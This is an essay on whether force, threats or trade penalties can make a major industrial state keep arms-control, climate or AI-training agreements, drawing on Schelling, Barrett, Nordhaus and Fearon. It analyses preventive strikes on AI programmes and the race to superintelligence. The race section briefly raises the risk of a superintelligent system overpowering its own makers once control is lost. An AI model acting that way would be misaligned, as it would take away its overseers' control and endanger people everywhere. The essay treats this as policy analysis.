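# Whether military force can enforce arms-control or collective-action agreements against a major industrial state

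## What enforcing an agreement by force means

Some international agreements achieve their purpose only if every powerful state keeps them. A limit on nuclear weapons, greenhouse-gas emissions or the training of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) loses much of its value if one large country carries on as before, and that country may gain an advantage because the others hold back. Suppose most states agree to limit a dangerous activity, but one large industrial state refuses, and talks and offers of money and trade fail to persuade it. The others start to consider force, such as a blockade, a threat of air strikes, or perhaps the strikes themselves. Whether force could work depends on what they want it to achieve and what sort of state they would use it against.

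In a collective-action agreement, each party gives something up to produce a benefit that all share. A free rider is a state that benefits from others' restraint without doing its share. Climate policy is the usual example. Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre (2013), in *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?*, note that no country can exclude another from the benefits of a more stable climate, and that eliminating all of Norway's emissions would lower the world total by only about 0.15 per cent. Nearly all the benefit of the cuts Norwegians paid for would go to people in other countries. A large state has a similar incentive to free ride, but its absence does far more damage.

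### Joining, complying and stopping

The word "enforcement" covers three aims that people often confuse: making an outsider join the agreement, making a party comply with what it has already signed, and stopping the activity whether or not the state doing it consents.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped the emissions of industrial countries, shows that a country can join a treaty and still fall far short of complying with it. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, and agreed to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level. By 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 per cent above that target, according to the economist Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). Canada withdrew in December 2011, and Hovi and colleagues quote its environment minister putting the cost of Kyoto at $14 billion, or $1,600 for every Canadian family.

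Punishing a state for cheating is difficult because, as Canada's exit suggests, the state can usually leave the agreement. Nordhaus (2015) traces this to sovereignty, since a state must consent before an agreement binds it, which makes all agreements essentially voluntary. A penalty for breaking the rules therefore works only if leaving would be worse for the state than accepting the penalty. Barrett (1998) had already concluded that the main constraint on cooperation is deterring free riders, and that enforcing compliance among members is a lesser problem.

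Signing an agreement may also commit a state to very little. China and India joined Kyoto because it did not require them to cut emissions, and Russia joined with a surplus of emission permits. After Washington announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan held out until they got generous accounting of the carbon their forests absorb. The treaty gained members but became less effective. If coercers forced a reluctant state to sign, it could likewise keep free riding inside the agreement.

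Even the strongest states sometimes comply under threat. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them, Washington kept them, and the European Union drew up retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, to begin in December 2003, less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before that date, and the EU never had to impose its own. According to Barrett, the threat worked because neither side thought of leaving the WTO, since outsiders can lose the low trade barriers that members enjoy. The demand was also modest compared with asking a government to give up a weapon or a technology that it thinks will decide its future.

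Neither Kyoto nor the WTO provides for stopping a state's activity without its consent. The standard example of doing so is Israel's 1981 air raid, which destroyed the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq. The raid's immediate success did not require Iraq to sign, promise or admit anything.

### Coercion and brute force

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, and most later writing relies on this distinction. Coercion means threatening or inflicting harm so that a state changes its choice. The state can still refuse, so coercion works only if the state cares enough about avoiding the harm to give in. Brute force means taking or destroying the thing in dispute, which does not require the state's consent.

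Schelling wrote that "brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." It can stop an activity that the agreement bans, but it cannot make a state join or comply. To join, a government has to ratify the agreement and pass laws. Complying requires even more collaboration, because officials must police their own laboratories and factories year after year and let foreign inspectors in. Only coercion can achieve these two aims, and it works by leaving the target a choice that it then makes in the coercer's favour.

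*Air Power Meets Clausewitz* (Mendes, 2019) disputes the premise that military coercion differs fundamentally from war. Schelling himself conceded that the difference lies as often in the intent as in the instrument. The early raids on London in 1940 threatened Londoners with pain, but Churchill saw them mainly as a drag on efficiency because they disrupted transport and made people late for work. A single air strike can therefore fall on both sides of the distinction. The distinction still applies to the outcome. If success requires the target to do something afterwards, or to refrain from something it could still do, the attacker is relying on coercion, whatever the aircraft have destroyed.

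Coercion comes in two forms. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop a state from starting something, as when NATO threatened nuclear war to keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe. Compellence is a threat meant to make a state do something or stop what it is already doing. In June 1945, after French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until the troops left, and de Gaulle withdrew them.

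Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, explains why compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A state that deters can prepare its response and wait, preferably for ever, whereas one that compels has to move first, set a deadline and say how far the other side must go. It also has to persuade the other side that compliance will end the pressure and not lead to a second demand, and it must be able to withstand the effects of its own pressure until it works. Schelling considers threats meant to stop an activity already under way close to compellence, because there too the coercer has to act and the target has to change course visibly. He adds that where compliance means sustained good behaviour, the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to resume the threat. Arms-control and AI agreements require such behaviour for decades.

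Warning a country without an advanced AI programme not to begin one is deterrence, whereas demanding that a leading AI state shut down what it is already running is compellence. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020), a guide for military officers, cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and put the success rate of compellence at about 35 per cent. The true rate may be higher, because the most effective threats never have to be carried out and some of them probably leave no record for scholars to count. But states seldom make such demands of countries that could devastate them in return, so the figure may be too optimistic for those cases.

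A coercer can threaten to make the forbidden aim unattainable (denial) or to inflict harm that outweighs the aim's value (punishment). For example, a state can deter an invasion by denial if its army can repel the attack, or by punishment if it threatens to bomb the invader's cities. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win*, which studied 40 cases from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War, found that coercion worked through denial and that punishment and attacks on leaders did not explain the successes. To stop an AI programme by denial, a coercer would have to convince the government that it could never finish the programme. Punishment would mean taking away something else the government values, such as trade.

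A preventive strike is meant to stop a distant danger, while a pre-emptive strike responds to an attack believed to be imminent. *The War of Fog*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor as preventive and Israel's 1967 attack on the Arab forces drawn up against it as pre-emptive. The difference greatly affects what the United Nations Charter allows. An attack on an AI programme that had not yet produced a dangerous system would almost always be preventive.

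### Which states count as major industrial states

A major industrial state has three features that each weaken a different tool of coercion: it can use its own industry to rebuild what an attacker destroys, it can retaliate on a large scale, and the states coercing it need its trade.

If the target can rebuild, brute force becomes coercion again. After the strike, its government decides whether to start again, and the attacker must either return repeatedly, occupy the country, or make the government choose not to rebuild, which is compellence. Biddle observes that an army in control of the ground does not need the enemy's cooperation and can even replace its government. Occupation is hardly an option against a country the size of China or the United States.

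The prospect of retaliation makes a threat less believable because the country that carries it out would be harmed in return. Nuclear weapons strengthen this effect more than anything else does, for a reason Schelling gave when the rival was the Soviet Union. Opposing military strengths can cancel each other, since two armies cannot both defeat one another, but each country can still devastate the other, even if it is losing on every front. Schelling thought it at best arguable that the United States could destroy much of Russia without suffering terrible damage in return.

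A state that coerces another while needing its goods or markets also harms itself. Which side depends more on the other can matter more than their relative size. Truman could press de Gaulle because the French army depended entirely on American supplies. In 1956 Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt their operation against Egypt. Britain was an industrial country with nuclear weapons, but it needed the United States much more than the United States needed it.

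Iran does not meet the definition. It has no nuclear weapons, its retaliation reaches mainly its own region, and its leverage over other economies comes more from its position beside the Strait of Hormuz than from what it produces. About 20 per cent of the world's seaborne oil exports passed through the strait before the 2026 war, according to UNN's *The Strait of Hormuz may remain a global problem* (2026). *The Iran war could last 'deep into 2027'* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that this leverage is weak unless the strait closes completely, which gives Iran reasons to escalate. President Trump had expected the war to end within four weeks, but *Six consequences after six months of war in Iran* (Lewis, Hunnicutt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran had not surrendered six months after the United States and Israel began their strikes. By October, oil exports from the region had rebounded,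 but Tehran was no nearer to accepting American terms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *More Oil, Same War* (2026). Even a state outside the definition can therefore resist force, and enforcement should be harder still against states that meet it.

Russia fits the definition, though not on every count. It meets the test on retaliation as fully as any country does, and its arms factories have kept working through years of sanctions. But its trade protects it less than it once did, because European buyers replaced much of its gas with supplies from elsewhere after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Japan in 1941 is the more instructive borderline case. It had heavy industry and a navy that could strike across the Pacific, but it had no nuclear weapons and relied on the United States for oil, which gave the United States leverage over it. A coalition could hurt Japan in 1941 with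 far less harm to itself than it would suffer in hurting China now, but it still ended up at war.

China today has all three features: a nuclear arsenal, an enormous manufacturing base, and trade on which most of its potential coercers rely. Its manufacturing base may be less help in replacing compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. A handful of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips, as Peter Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, so a country that can replace a bridge or a power station within months may need years to replace its best chips. The ability to rebuild therefore has to be judged separately for each kind of target. The same definition covers the United States, which could equally be the state that refuses.

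### The company and its government

Companies build most advanced AI, and a company is normally subject to its own government. A state that has agreed to limits can impose them through licences, inspections, courts and, in the last resort, the police. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes such a regime, in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, enforce the ban at home, and let others verify it. No foreign state needs to threaten anyone as long as that arrangement holds.

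Force between states becomes an issue when a government shields the company or is itself the developer. Barnett expects companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation, and a government may reject restraint largely because its firms persuaded it to. This can make a company's defiance hard to distinguish from a state's refusal. A government that will not admit inspectors to its military data centres also cannot prove that it has no secret programme, so its rivals may consider using force against a programme that does not exist.

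Barnett suggests that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might manage a small number of states that refuse, and that military action to disrupt AI development might be necessary in extreme cases. He grants that leaders might hesitate to take such action, but thinks that those worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to follow through. His argument concerns leaders' willingness to act, but it does not show that a strike would achieve its aim or that leaders would remain willing once the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

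His own account of the technology also implies limits on what force could stop. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Running the finished model takes only a single cluster of a few chips, and the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy. An attack might halt training, but it could not eliminate a model that already existed, and nobody yet knows how to verify that a government has deleted every copy.

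### The kinds of evidence

No state has tried to bomb a nuclear-armed industrial power into keeping a treaty, so the evidence is all indirect. Formal models of free-riding and threats can show whether a plan fits the interests of those who would have to carry it out, but their conclusions are only as good as their assumptions about what leaders want and know. Historical cases show what motivated leaders and what mistakes they made, but even the closest cases are imperfect matches. Interwar Germany and Japan had industry but no nuclear weapons. No state attacked the Soviet or Chinese bomb programmes, so those cases can show why governments held back but not what an attack would have achieved.

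Statistical studies pool many more episodes, but they mix small demands with large ones and weak targets with strong ones. The record of sanctions and export controls includes large industrial economies, but it concerns economic pressure and bears on military force only by comparison. Legal and ethical arguments can establish what states may do and can help predict who would support them, but they can't settle whether a strike would work. The AI proposals, from draft treaties to plans for threatening data centres, are evidence of what their drafters believe would deter a rival, but no government has yet tested any of them.

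## Models of free-riding and enforcement

The usual argument for coercing free riders goes back to the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that a large group of self-interested members will not supply a common good, even one they all want, unless something compels them or rewards them individually. A small group can manage without compulsion because its members can respond to one another's behaviour in kind. Governments use taxes and courts to deal with the problem at home, but no court or tax office has that power over governments. If Olson was right, the states that want an agreement also have to do the compelling.

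Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, formally proved Olson's verbal argument for states and found that how small a group must be to cooperate fully depends on the costs and benefits. Full cooperation can fail with three countries or succeed with 200. His model is simple enough to work through by hand.

### A treaty among 100 states

In a model with 100 equal states, each state that restrains itself gives up 3.5 and provides every state, itself included, with a benefit of 1. Restraint therefore leaves a state 2.5 worse off than if it had not restrained itself, however many others do the same. If all 100 restrain themselves, each ends up with 100 − 3.5 = 96.5, and if none does, each gets 0. Each state does best when all the others restrain themselves and it does not.

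In the next model, states choose whether to join a treaty. The members decide together whether to restrain themselves, and do so only if restraint leaves them better off as a group. States that don't join carry on as before.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (restraint would bring −0.5, so they do nothing) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
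| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 100 | 96.5 | no outsiders | 99 |

Four is the only stable size for a treaty that achieves anything. If one of four members left, the other three would stop restraining themselves and the leaver's payoff would drop from 0.5 to 0. A fifth state would not join, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 1.5. In any larger treaty, a member gains by leaving, since it saves 3.5 and loses only 1 while the rest keep restraining themselves. A treaty with three members does nothing, and an outsider would gain by becoming the fourth. The four-member treaty produces 4 per cent of the gain available from universal restraint, and each outsider's payoff is eight times a member's.

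Suppose each state gave up 99.5 through restraint instead of 3.5. No group smaller than 100 would then gain from restraint, so all 100 states would join and stay, and each would gain 0.5. This illustrates Barrett's result that a treaty including every state is self-enforcing only when there is little to gain from it.

The limit is still four parties when states deal with each other year after year, if they can renegotiate punishments. Sufficiently patient states could sustain a larger treaty by threatening to end cooperation for good after a single breach, but Barrett objects that they would renegotiate as soon as someone tested the threat. He therefore considers a milder punishment, in which the cheat makes amends by restraining itself for a period while the others do not. With 100 parties, the 99 punishers would each get 1 during the punishment, from the cheat's restraint alone, but 96.5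 if they forgave it at once. They would therefore forgive it, and a state thinking of cheating can work this out beforehand. With four parties, punishing still brings each punisher 1 and forgiving brings only 0.5, so the threat is believable, but with five, forgiving brings 1.5 and the threat fails.

Real states are far from equal, as Barrett admits, and some treaties have far more members than this kind of model predicts. Domestic politics may partly explain the larger memberships. In *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, Harstad and Kessler (2024) assume that politicians want future policy to be green but are tempted to raise consumption while in office. In their model, a treaty helps politicians commit to greener policy, so more countries sign, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. But this effect is strongest where little of the benefit spills across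 borders, and dangerous weapons and AI systems are a problem precisely because their effects spill across borders.

### Who pays for the penalty

A state that leaves the treaty when all 100 states belong raises its payoff from 96.5 to 99, a gain of 2.5. Any penalty above 2.5 on each outsider removes that gain. Since the advantage of staying out is the same however many others have joined, the penalty would keep all 100 in the treaty. This looks very favorable, because the threat of a 2.6 penalty secures 96.5 for every state and, if it works, nobody has to carry it out.

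Some state must still be willing to inflict the harm, and one more member is worth only 1 to each of the other states. If the enforcer loses as much as the outsider it harms, a state enforcing alone loses more than 2.5 to gain 1. It would do so only if it lost less than 0.4 for each unit of harm it inflicted. The remaining 98 states would each gain 1 and lose nothing.

Punishment is therefore a public good too. Three enforcers could share the burden and each gain slightly, but each would prefer to leave the task to the others. They could threaten to punish states that refuse to help, but that punishment would also burden whoever carried it out. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, adds that bigger temptations require bigger punishments, which usually burden the enforcers more and so make the threat harder to believe.

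If one outsider is as large as 20 of the others, its restraint is worth 20 to every other state, which gives a lone enforcer a much better reason to act. But the outsider also gains more by refusing. If it would lose 70 through restraint and expects a benefit of 20 in return, the penalty has to exceed 50, and the enforcer again gives up 2.5 for every 1 it gains, the same ratio as with a smaller outsider.

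Enforcement is less worthwhile against a large state because it can retaliate and because others need its trade. If the enforcers lose two units for each unit of harm they inflict, they lose more than 100 in total to gain something worth 20 to each of them, so at least six must share the loss. They can share lost trade this way, but a military reprisal is harder to share because the target chooses which state to attack. Each enforcer therefore has a strong reason to let another take the lead.

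If this large outsider were really 20 ordinary states merged into one, however, it would count the benefit to all 20 parts, a total of 400, and would accept a cost of 70 without pressure. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, gets a similar result for carbon prices, which are charges on each ton of carbon dioxide. A country acting purely for itself would set its price at the worldwide damage from a ton multiplied by its share of world output. A country with a fifth of world output would therefore set its price at a fifth of that damage, while a tiny country would set a price near zero.

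In theory, large states have less reason to free ride than small ones. A very large state that still refuses to cooperate probably sees less danger than other states do, or more to gain from continuing. This makes coercion harder, because the penalty needed depends on beliefs that the coercing states can't observe.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus distinguishes internal penalties from external ones. An internal penalty uses only the choices the treaty covers, as when a country resumes its own emissions to punish another for cheating. A tariff that punishes a country for killing whales is external because trade is unrelated to the supply of whales. He finds that coalitions without external penalties stay tiny. In his version of the model, ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient one.

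Nordhaus's climate club adds an external penalty. Members agree on a minimum domestic carbon price, for example $25 a ton, and each chooses how to reach it. They trade with one another as before but charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of carbon content. The tariff is meant to make staying out more expensive than joining. Nordhaus calculates that a fairly low rate would bring high participation as long as the target price does not exceed $50. *Climate Club*, Peterson's proposal based on this work, gives the rate at second hand as 4 per cent.

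A tariff works well here because the countries that impose it can gain from it. Nordhaus lists among the conditions for a successful club that members can exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost to themselves. A large bloc of importers can do better than that, since it collects the revenue and can shift part of the burden onto foreign sellers. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, design their penalties to transfer as much welfare as possible from free riders to members. Such penalties largely remove the problem of who pays for enforcement, at least until the target retaliates.

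In this model, the climate club survives even when outsiders can retaliate with trade taxes of their own. If the European Union and the United States are the founders, every other country, including China, joins at a carbon price of up to $53 a ton, and world emissions fall by 18.6 per cent. If China is also a founder, the price can rise to $89 and the emissions cut to 28 per cent. Border taxes on the carbon in imports, which offer no exemption for joining a club, deliver only 3.4 per cent of what ideal worldwide carbon pricing would achieve.

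These results are encouraging for trade penalties, but they come from simulations in which governments weigh only economic costs and benefits. Nordhaus acknowledges that he leaves out ideology and short-sightedness. In the later model, an outsider can respond only with trade taxes, so the model excludes military pressure.

The comparison between $53 and $89 also matters for any agreement that a very large state refuses to join. A club without China among its founders has to ask for less because it accounts for a smaller share of world markets. When a major industrial state stays out, the coalition loses both a member and one of its strongest potential enforcers.

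### What force would add to a tariff

The most a state can lose from a trade cutoff is the value of the trade. A government that expects a technology to decide its survival may well accept that loss, especially if it trades little. Military force can inflict a far greater loss. It also requires fewer participants, since one well-armed state can carry out an air strike, whereas a tariff needs the cooperation of most of the target's customers. If a strike stops the forbidden activity, every other state benefits until the activity resumes.

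Unlike a tariff, military force brings the enforcers no revenue, and they must fund the operation and absorb any retaliation. They can set a tariff just high enough to outweigh the advantage of staying out, keep it in place for years, and lift it when the state joins. They can't adjust a bombing campaign as finely or undo it. Only a few states can attack a major industrial state, so they would bear nearly all the burden of providing a benefit that everyone shares. In these models, force therefore makes most sense when the activity threatens the enforcer so gravely that it would act alone, even though other states would benefit without contributing.

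### Whether treaties need enforcement at all

Many legal scholars doubt that states need to be coerced. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that states mostly keep their treaties, and that most failures are not deliberate. For example, the text may be ambiguous, or the government may lack the money or staff to do what it promised. Sanctions do little about such failures. Barrett quotes their view that the authority to impose sanctions is rare in treaties and "likely to be ineffective when used."

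George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance is high because treaties require so little. They argued that states avoid deeper agreements because they are unwilling or unable to bear the burden of enforcing them. A record of keeping easy promises is therefore almost no evidence that states will keep hard ones. In the example above, every state would comply with a treaty that required almost no sacrifice, but that wouldn't show that the same states would comply with one that left each of them 3.5 worse off.

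Barrett granted the Chayeses' main claim by assuming that every state complies with every treaty it signs, and then asked how many states would sign. In the example, the number is still four. Full compliance does not increase the number of signatories, because no rule of international law obliges a state to join.

The most a member can gain by cheating is what it would gain by leaving, which is 2.5 here. A penalty large enough to keep it in the treaty is therefore also large enough to deter it from cheating. But this holds only if the other members can see the cheating, and Barrett's model assumes that all actions are public. For an agreement to limit AI training, that assumption would be far from true without inspectors.

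Barrett is closer to Downs and his colleagues on the size of the problem. As Kyoto showed, a treaty can gain members by requiring little of them, and Barrett counts that as free-riding even if every country joins. The Chayeses' argument is still relevant when a member is unable to comply, since bombing or sanctions would then punish incapacity. It does not apply to a leading AI state that understands the agreement and declines to join.

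### When nobody gains by defecting

All of this assumes that one defector leaves the others' benefit nearly intact, which is not true of some dangers. Suppose the 100 states get their benefit of 100 only if all of them hold back. A state that left would see its payoff fall from 96.5 to 0, so no state would leave and the treaty would need no penalty.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work) resembles this second case. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome and races only if it expects the other to race. In their two-state example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

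Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 10p, and racing has an expected payoff of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when p exceeds one ninth, about 11 per cent. The exact figure means little because the payoffs are made up, but the example shows why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

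Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the payoffs as they think advocates of racing see them. Mutual restraint brings 3 to each side and a mutual race brings 2. A lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so trusting the other side to hold back doesn't change the decision. They reject these payoffs, and first cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risks it creates. That change alone still leaves racing as the better choice for each side. The important disagreement is over whether being the only state with superintelligence would be better or worse than neither side having it.

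Katzke and Futerman give three reasons why it would be worse. Rivals who expected permanent defeat would have reason to attack before the project was finished. A system able to overpower the armies of great powers would endanger its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that force is unlikely to be necessary for enforcement, because leaders who understood these risks would not want to defect.

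The argument still depends partly on force. One of the three reasons they give for why racing alone turns out so badly is the risk that rivals will attack, and they write that the prospect of such a conflict "may be enforcement enough." Anyone who doubts that a nuclear-armed state would be attacked has to rely on the other two reasons, loss of control and the concentration of power at home.

The more serious objection is that leaders may not see the situation this way. Katzke and Futerman assume rational, well-informed governments, but give an example in which such a government still races. Suppose Washington puts the chance of losing control of its own system at 10 per cent, and the chance that China will build one if America does not at 20 per cent. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will race, even though it accepts a 10 per cent risk to human survival. Verification might lower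 the 20 per cent estimate, but it would not change a government's belief that its own risk of losing control is near zero.

The American government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and, as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, calls an American victory "imperative". Such slogans are weak evidence of what leaders privately believe, but they give some reason to worry that the government does not regard winning as a disaster.

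The trust-dilemma argument also applies only to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart. A state that ignored a limit on ordinary frontier models could expect commercial and military gains, like the outsiders in Barrett's model. Nobody knows exactly how capable a system must be before it endangers its own makers, so one government might see a treaty as a pact against mutual ruin while another saw the same treaty as a demand that it give up its lead.

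The right response to a refusing government depends on which of these views it holds. If it would hold back but fears that its rivals are cheating, it needs inspections and other evidence of their restraint, and a threat of attack could easily make its fear worse. If it believes that it can win the race and control the result, inspections will not change its mind. Its rivals would have to convince it that the danger is real or threaten it with a loss greater than the gain it expects, and some of them would have to accept the harm they would suffer in carrying out that threat.

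## Models of threats and preventive war

A threat of military force works only if two conditions hold. The target yields if the probability of a strike, multiplied by the damage it would do, exceeds the value of what the target must give up. The coercer strikes if the probability that the strike will work, multiplied by the loss it would avert, exceeds the coercer's own losses from striking, including those from retaliation. If the target estimates that the coercer would lose more than it gained by striking, it will treat the threat as a bluff, and a threat of greater damage will make little difference.

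### What a strike is worth

Suppose a state values its weapons programme at 100 and an attack would do the state 200 worth of damage. These figures are illustrative, and only their ratio matters. The state gives up the programme if it thinks the chance of an attack is above one half.

Suppose also that the coercer would lose 100 if the programme succeeded. Against a weak state, a strike has a 0.8 chance of working and brings losses of 10, so it is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. Against an industrial state with nuclear weapons, the chance of success falls to 0.3 because the target can rebuild, and the losses from striking rise to 200 because it can retaliate. The strike is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 200 = −170. It would be worthwhile only if the loss averted exceeded 200 ÷ 0.3, or about 667.

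Retaliation accounts for most of the change. A strike would be worthwhile once the loss exceeded about 33 if the target could rebuild but not retaliate, whereas the threshold would be 250 if it could retaliate but not rebuild.

Even these figures understate the attacker's costs, because they cover only one strike, and the attacker has to strike again if the target rebuilds.

### When the feared loss is extinction

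Some people believe that a superintelligence built without adequate safeguards could kill everyone. Suppose a government shares this view and counts human extinction as a loss of 10,000 on the same scale. If it thinks a rival's programme has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, the loss averted is 1,000, and a strike is worth 300 − 200 = 100. If it puts the chance at 1 per cent, the loss averted is 100, and the strike is again worth −170. The strike breaks even at a chance of just under 7 per cent.

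| Target and belief | Chance of success | Loss averted | Cost | Worth of a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak state | 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| Industrial nuclear state | 0.3 | 100 | 200 | −170 |
| The same, with a 10 per cent chance of extinction | 0.3 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| The same, if the strike leads to nuclear war | 0.3 | 1,000 | 2,000 | −1,700 |

The second and third rows assume the same forces for both countries and differ only in the coercer's opinion about AI. That difference is enough to make a foolish strike worthwhile, and experts disagree by far more than the gap between 1 and 10 per cent. The calculation assumes that a failed strike leaves the danger unchanged. If the target rebuilt in secret and with less care, the strike would have increased the danger.

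A target that does not share the belief may doubt the threat. Suppose its leaders put the risk at 1 per cent and assume that the coercer's leaders privately do too. They will then calculate a value of −170 and carry on. The coercer can insist that it is frightened, but a bluffing government would say the same.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that one of the two main reasons rational governments go to war is that each knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and gains by exaggerating them. He analyses a simple game in which one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand and only the other knows its own cost of war. Letting the second state announce its resolve beforehand changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, because it would claim to be resolute whatever its true cost of war.

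According to Fearon, before Japan attacked in 1904, Russian leaders refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria largely because they believed that Japan would not dare go to war. Japan's chief of staff thought it had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. The Russians would not have believed Japan's claims about how good its army was, and explaining how it planned to win might have cost Japan the victory. A state with a secret means of disabling a rival's data centres would have the same problem.

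A coercer might convince a sceptical target by making a sacrifice that a bluffing government would not make. The obvious one is to halt its own frontier AI work first. If a government warns of extinction while its own companies race ahead, its rival has good reason to think that it mainly wants to win.

A coercer can also gain by seeming less than fully rational. Schelling illustrates this with Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist supplies anarchists with explosives and the police leave him alone because they believe he would blow himself up along with them. But a government that seems willing to accept catastrophe may find it harder to persuade anyone that it will stop once it gets what it wants.

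### Why a threat needs an assurance

Schelling argued that a threat to hurt a target for refusing works only when paired with an assurance, perhaps unspoken, that the target will escape the harm if it complies. The target therefore compares the chance of an attack if it refuses with the chance of one if it complies.

In the earlier example, a 0.6 chance of an attack causing 200 worth of damage is an expected loss of 120, enough to make a state give up a programme worth 100. But if the state thinks it would still face a 0.2 chance of attack after complying, compliance lowers the chance by only 0.4 and the expected loss by only 80, so it refuses. Moving more bombers within range may not help, because it could raise the chance of attack whether or not the state complies.

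Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that deterrence needs assurances as much as compellence does. Assurances are usually easier to make credible in deterrence, though, because a state that has not started the forbidden activity has so far gone unharmed and can expect that to continue. A target of compellence must believe that pressure already under way will end, and it must abandon something it has already invested in.

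Some demands are so large that no assurance is likely to persuade the target to comply. Haun observes in *Coercion, Survival, and War* that policy makers often mismatch demands and threats, and that conceding some demands would endanger the target's survival. A leading AI state might see an order to shut down as a threat to its survival, particularly if the states giving the order kept their own chips. Limits that also bound the coercers would make the demand smaller and reassure the target more than a promise would.

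### Why strong coercers meet resistance

Sechser (2010) observes in *Goliath's Curse* that states usually make compellent threats against much weaker opponents, and that these threats often fail. He argues that targets resist because giving in would earn them a reputation for giving in. A coercer that recognises this reputational harm can offset it with a side payment or a smaller demand, but Sechser argues that military strength makes coercers more likely to underestimate the harm and offer too little.

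Suppose that the target expects damage of 120 if it refuses, values the programme at 100 and would suffer reputational damage of 40 if it yielded. It would lose 140 by yielding, so it refuses, but compensation of a little over 20 would change its mind. A coercer that estimates the reputational damage at only 10 thinks the target would lose 110 by yielding and expects it to do so. The coercer therefore offers no compensation and ends up in a war it did not expect.

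Sechser uses the example of 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded territory from Finland, and Finland, though far weaker, chose to fight. Fearon explains the refusal somewhat differently. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad, and the Finns feared he would use the advantage the islands gave him to press for more. If reputation was the obstacle, compensation might have removed it, but if losing the islands would have made the next demand harder to resist, compensation would have had to restore Finland's lost strength. A state that gives up a lead in AI would face both problems, so money alone may not be enough.

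Sechser's argument concerns contests between a strong state and a much weaker one, so it applies only in part to the United States and China, which are more evenly matched. A coercer that expects a ruinous war has a strong reason to find out what its target needs and to offer it. But great powers also fight for their reputations. Fearon mentions that scholars sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. Either country would have to consider what its allies and rivals would conclude if it shut down its most advanced industry under threat.

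### How a fast shift in power can make war rational

Fearon's larger question is why rational states ever fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 from the fighting itself. Each can expect 30 from fighting, so any division that gives each more than 30 is better for both than war.

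Besides hidden information, Fearon identifies a commitment problem. Both states may prefer a deal to war, but if one will later have good reason to break it, the other cannot rely on it. This can happen when one state is about to become much stronger.

Suppose two states dispute an asset that yields 100 a year forever. Both value each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, so the asset is worth 1,000 to whoever holds it. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30 per cent chance from next year on. The winner takes the whole asset, and war costs each side 200.

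Attacking now is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 200 = 300 to the declining state. A war next year would be worth only 0.3 × 1,000 − 200 = 100, so the rising state can then prevent war by giving it just 10 a year. Even if the rising state gives up the entire 100 available this year, peace is worth only 100 + 90 = 190 to the declining state, so it attacks now.

Both states lose by going to war. A permanent division of 60 a year for the rising state and 40 for the declining one would be worth 600 and 400, whereas war is worth 300 to each. The rising state would gladly promise this division, but nobody could enforce the promise, and next year the rising state could take 90 without having to fight.

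A slower shift in power can make preventive war irrational. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 45 per cent, a war next year would still be worth 250 to it and peace could be worth up to 100 + 225 = 325, so it would have no reason to attack. In Fearon's general formula, preventive war becomes rational when the expected loss of military power is too large relative to the declining state's cost of fighting.

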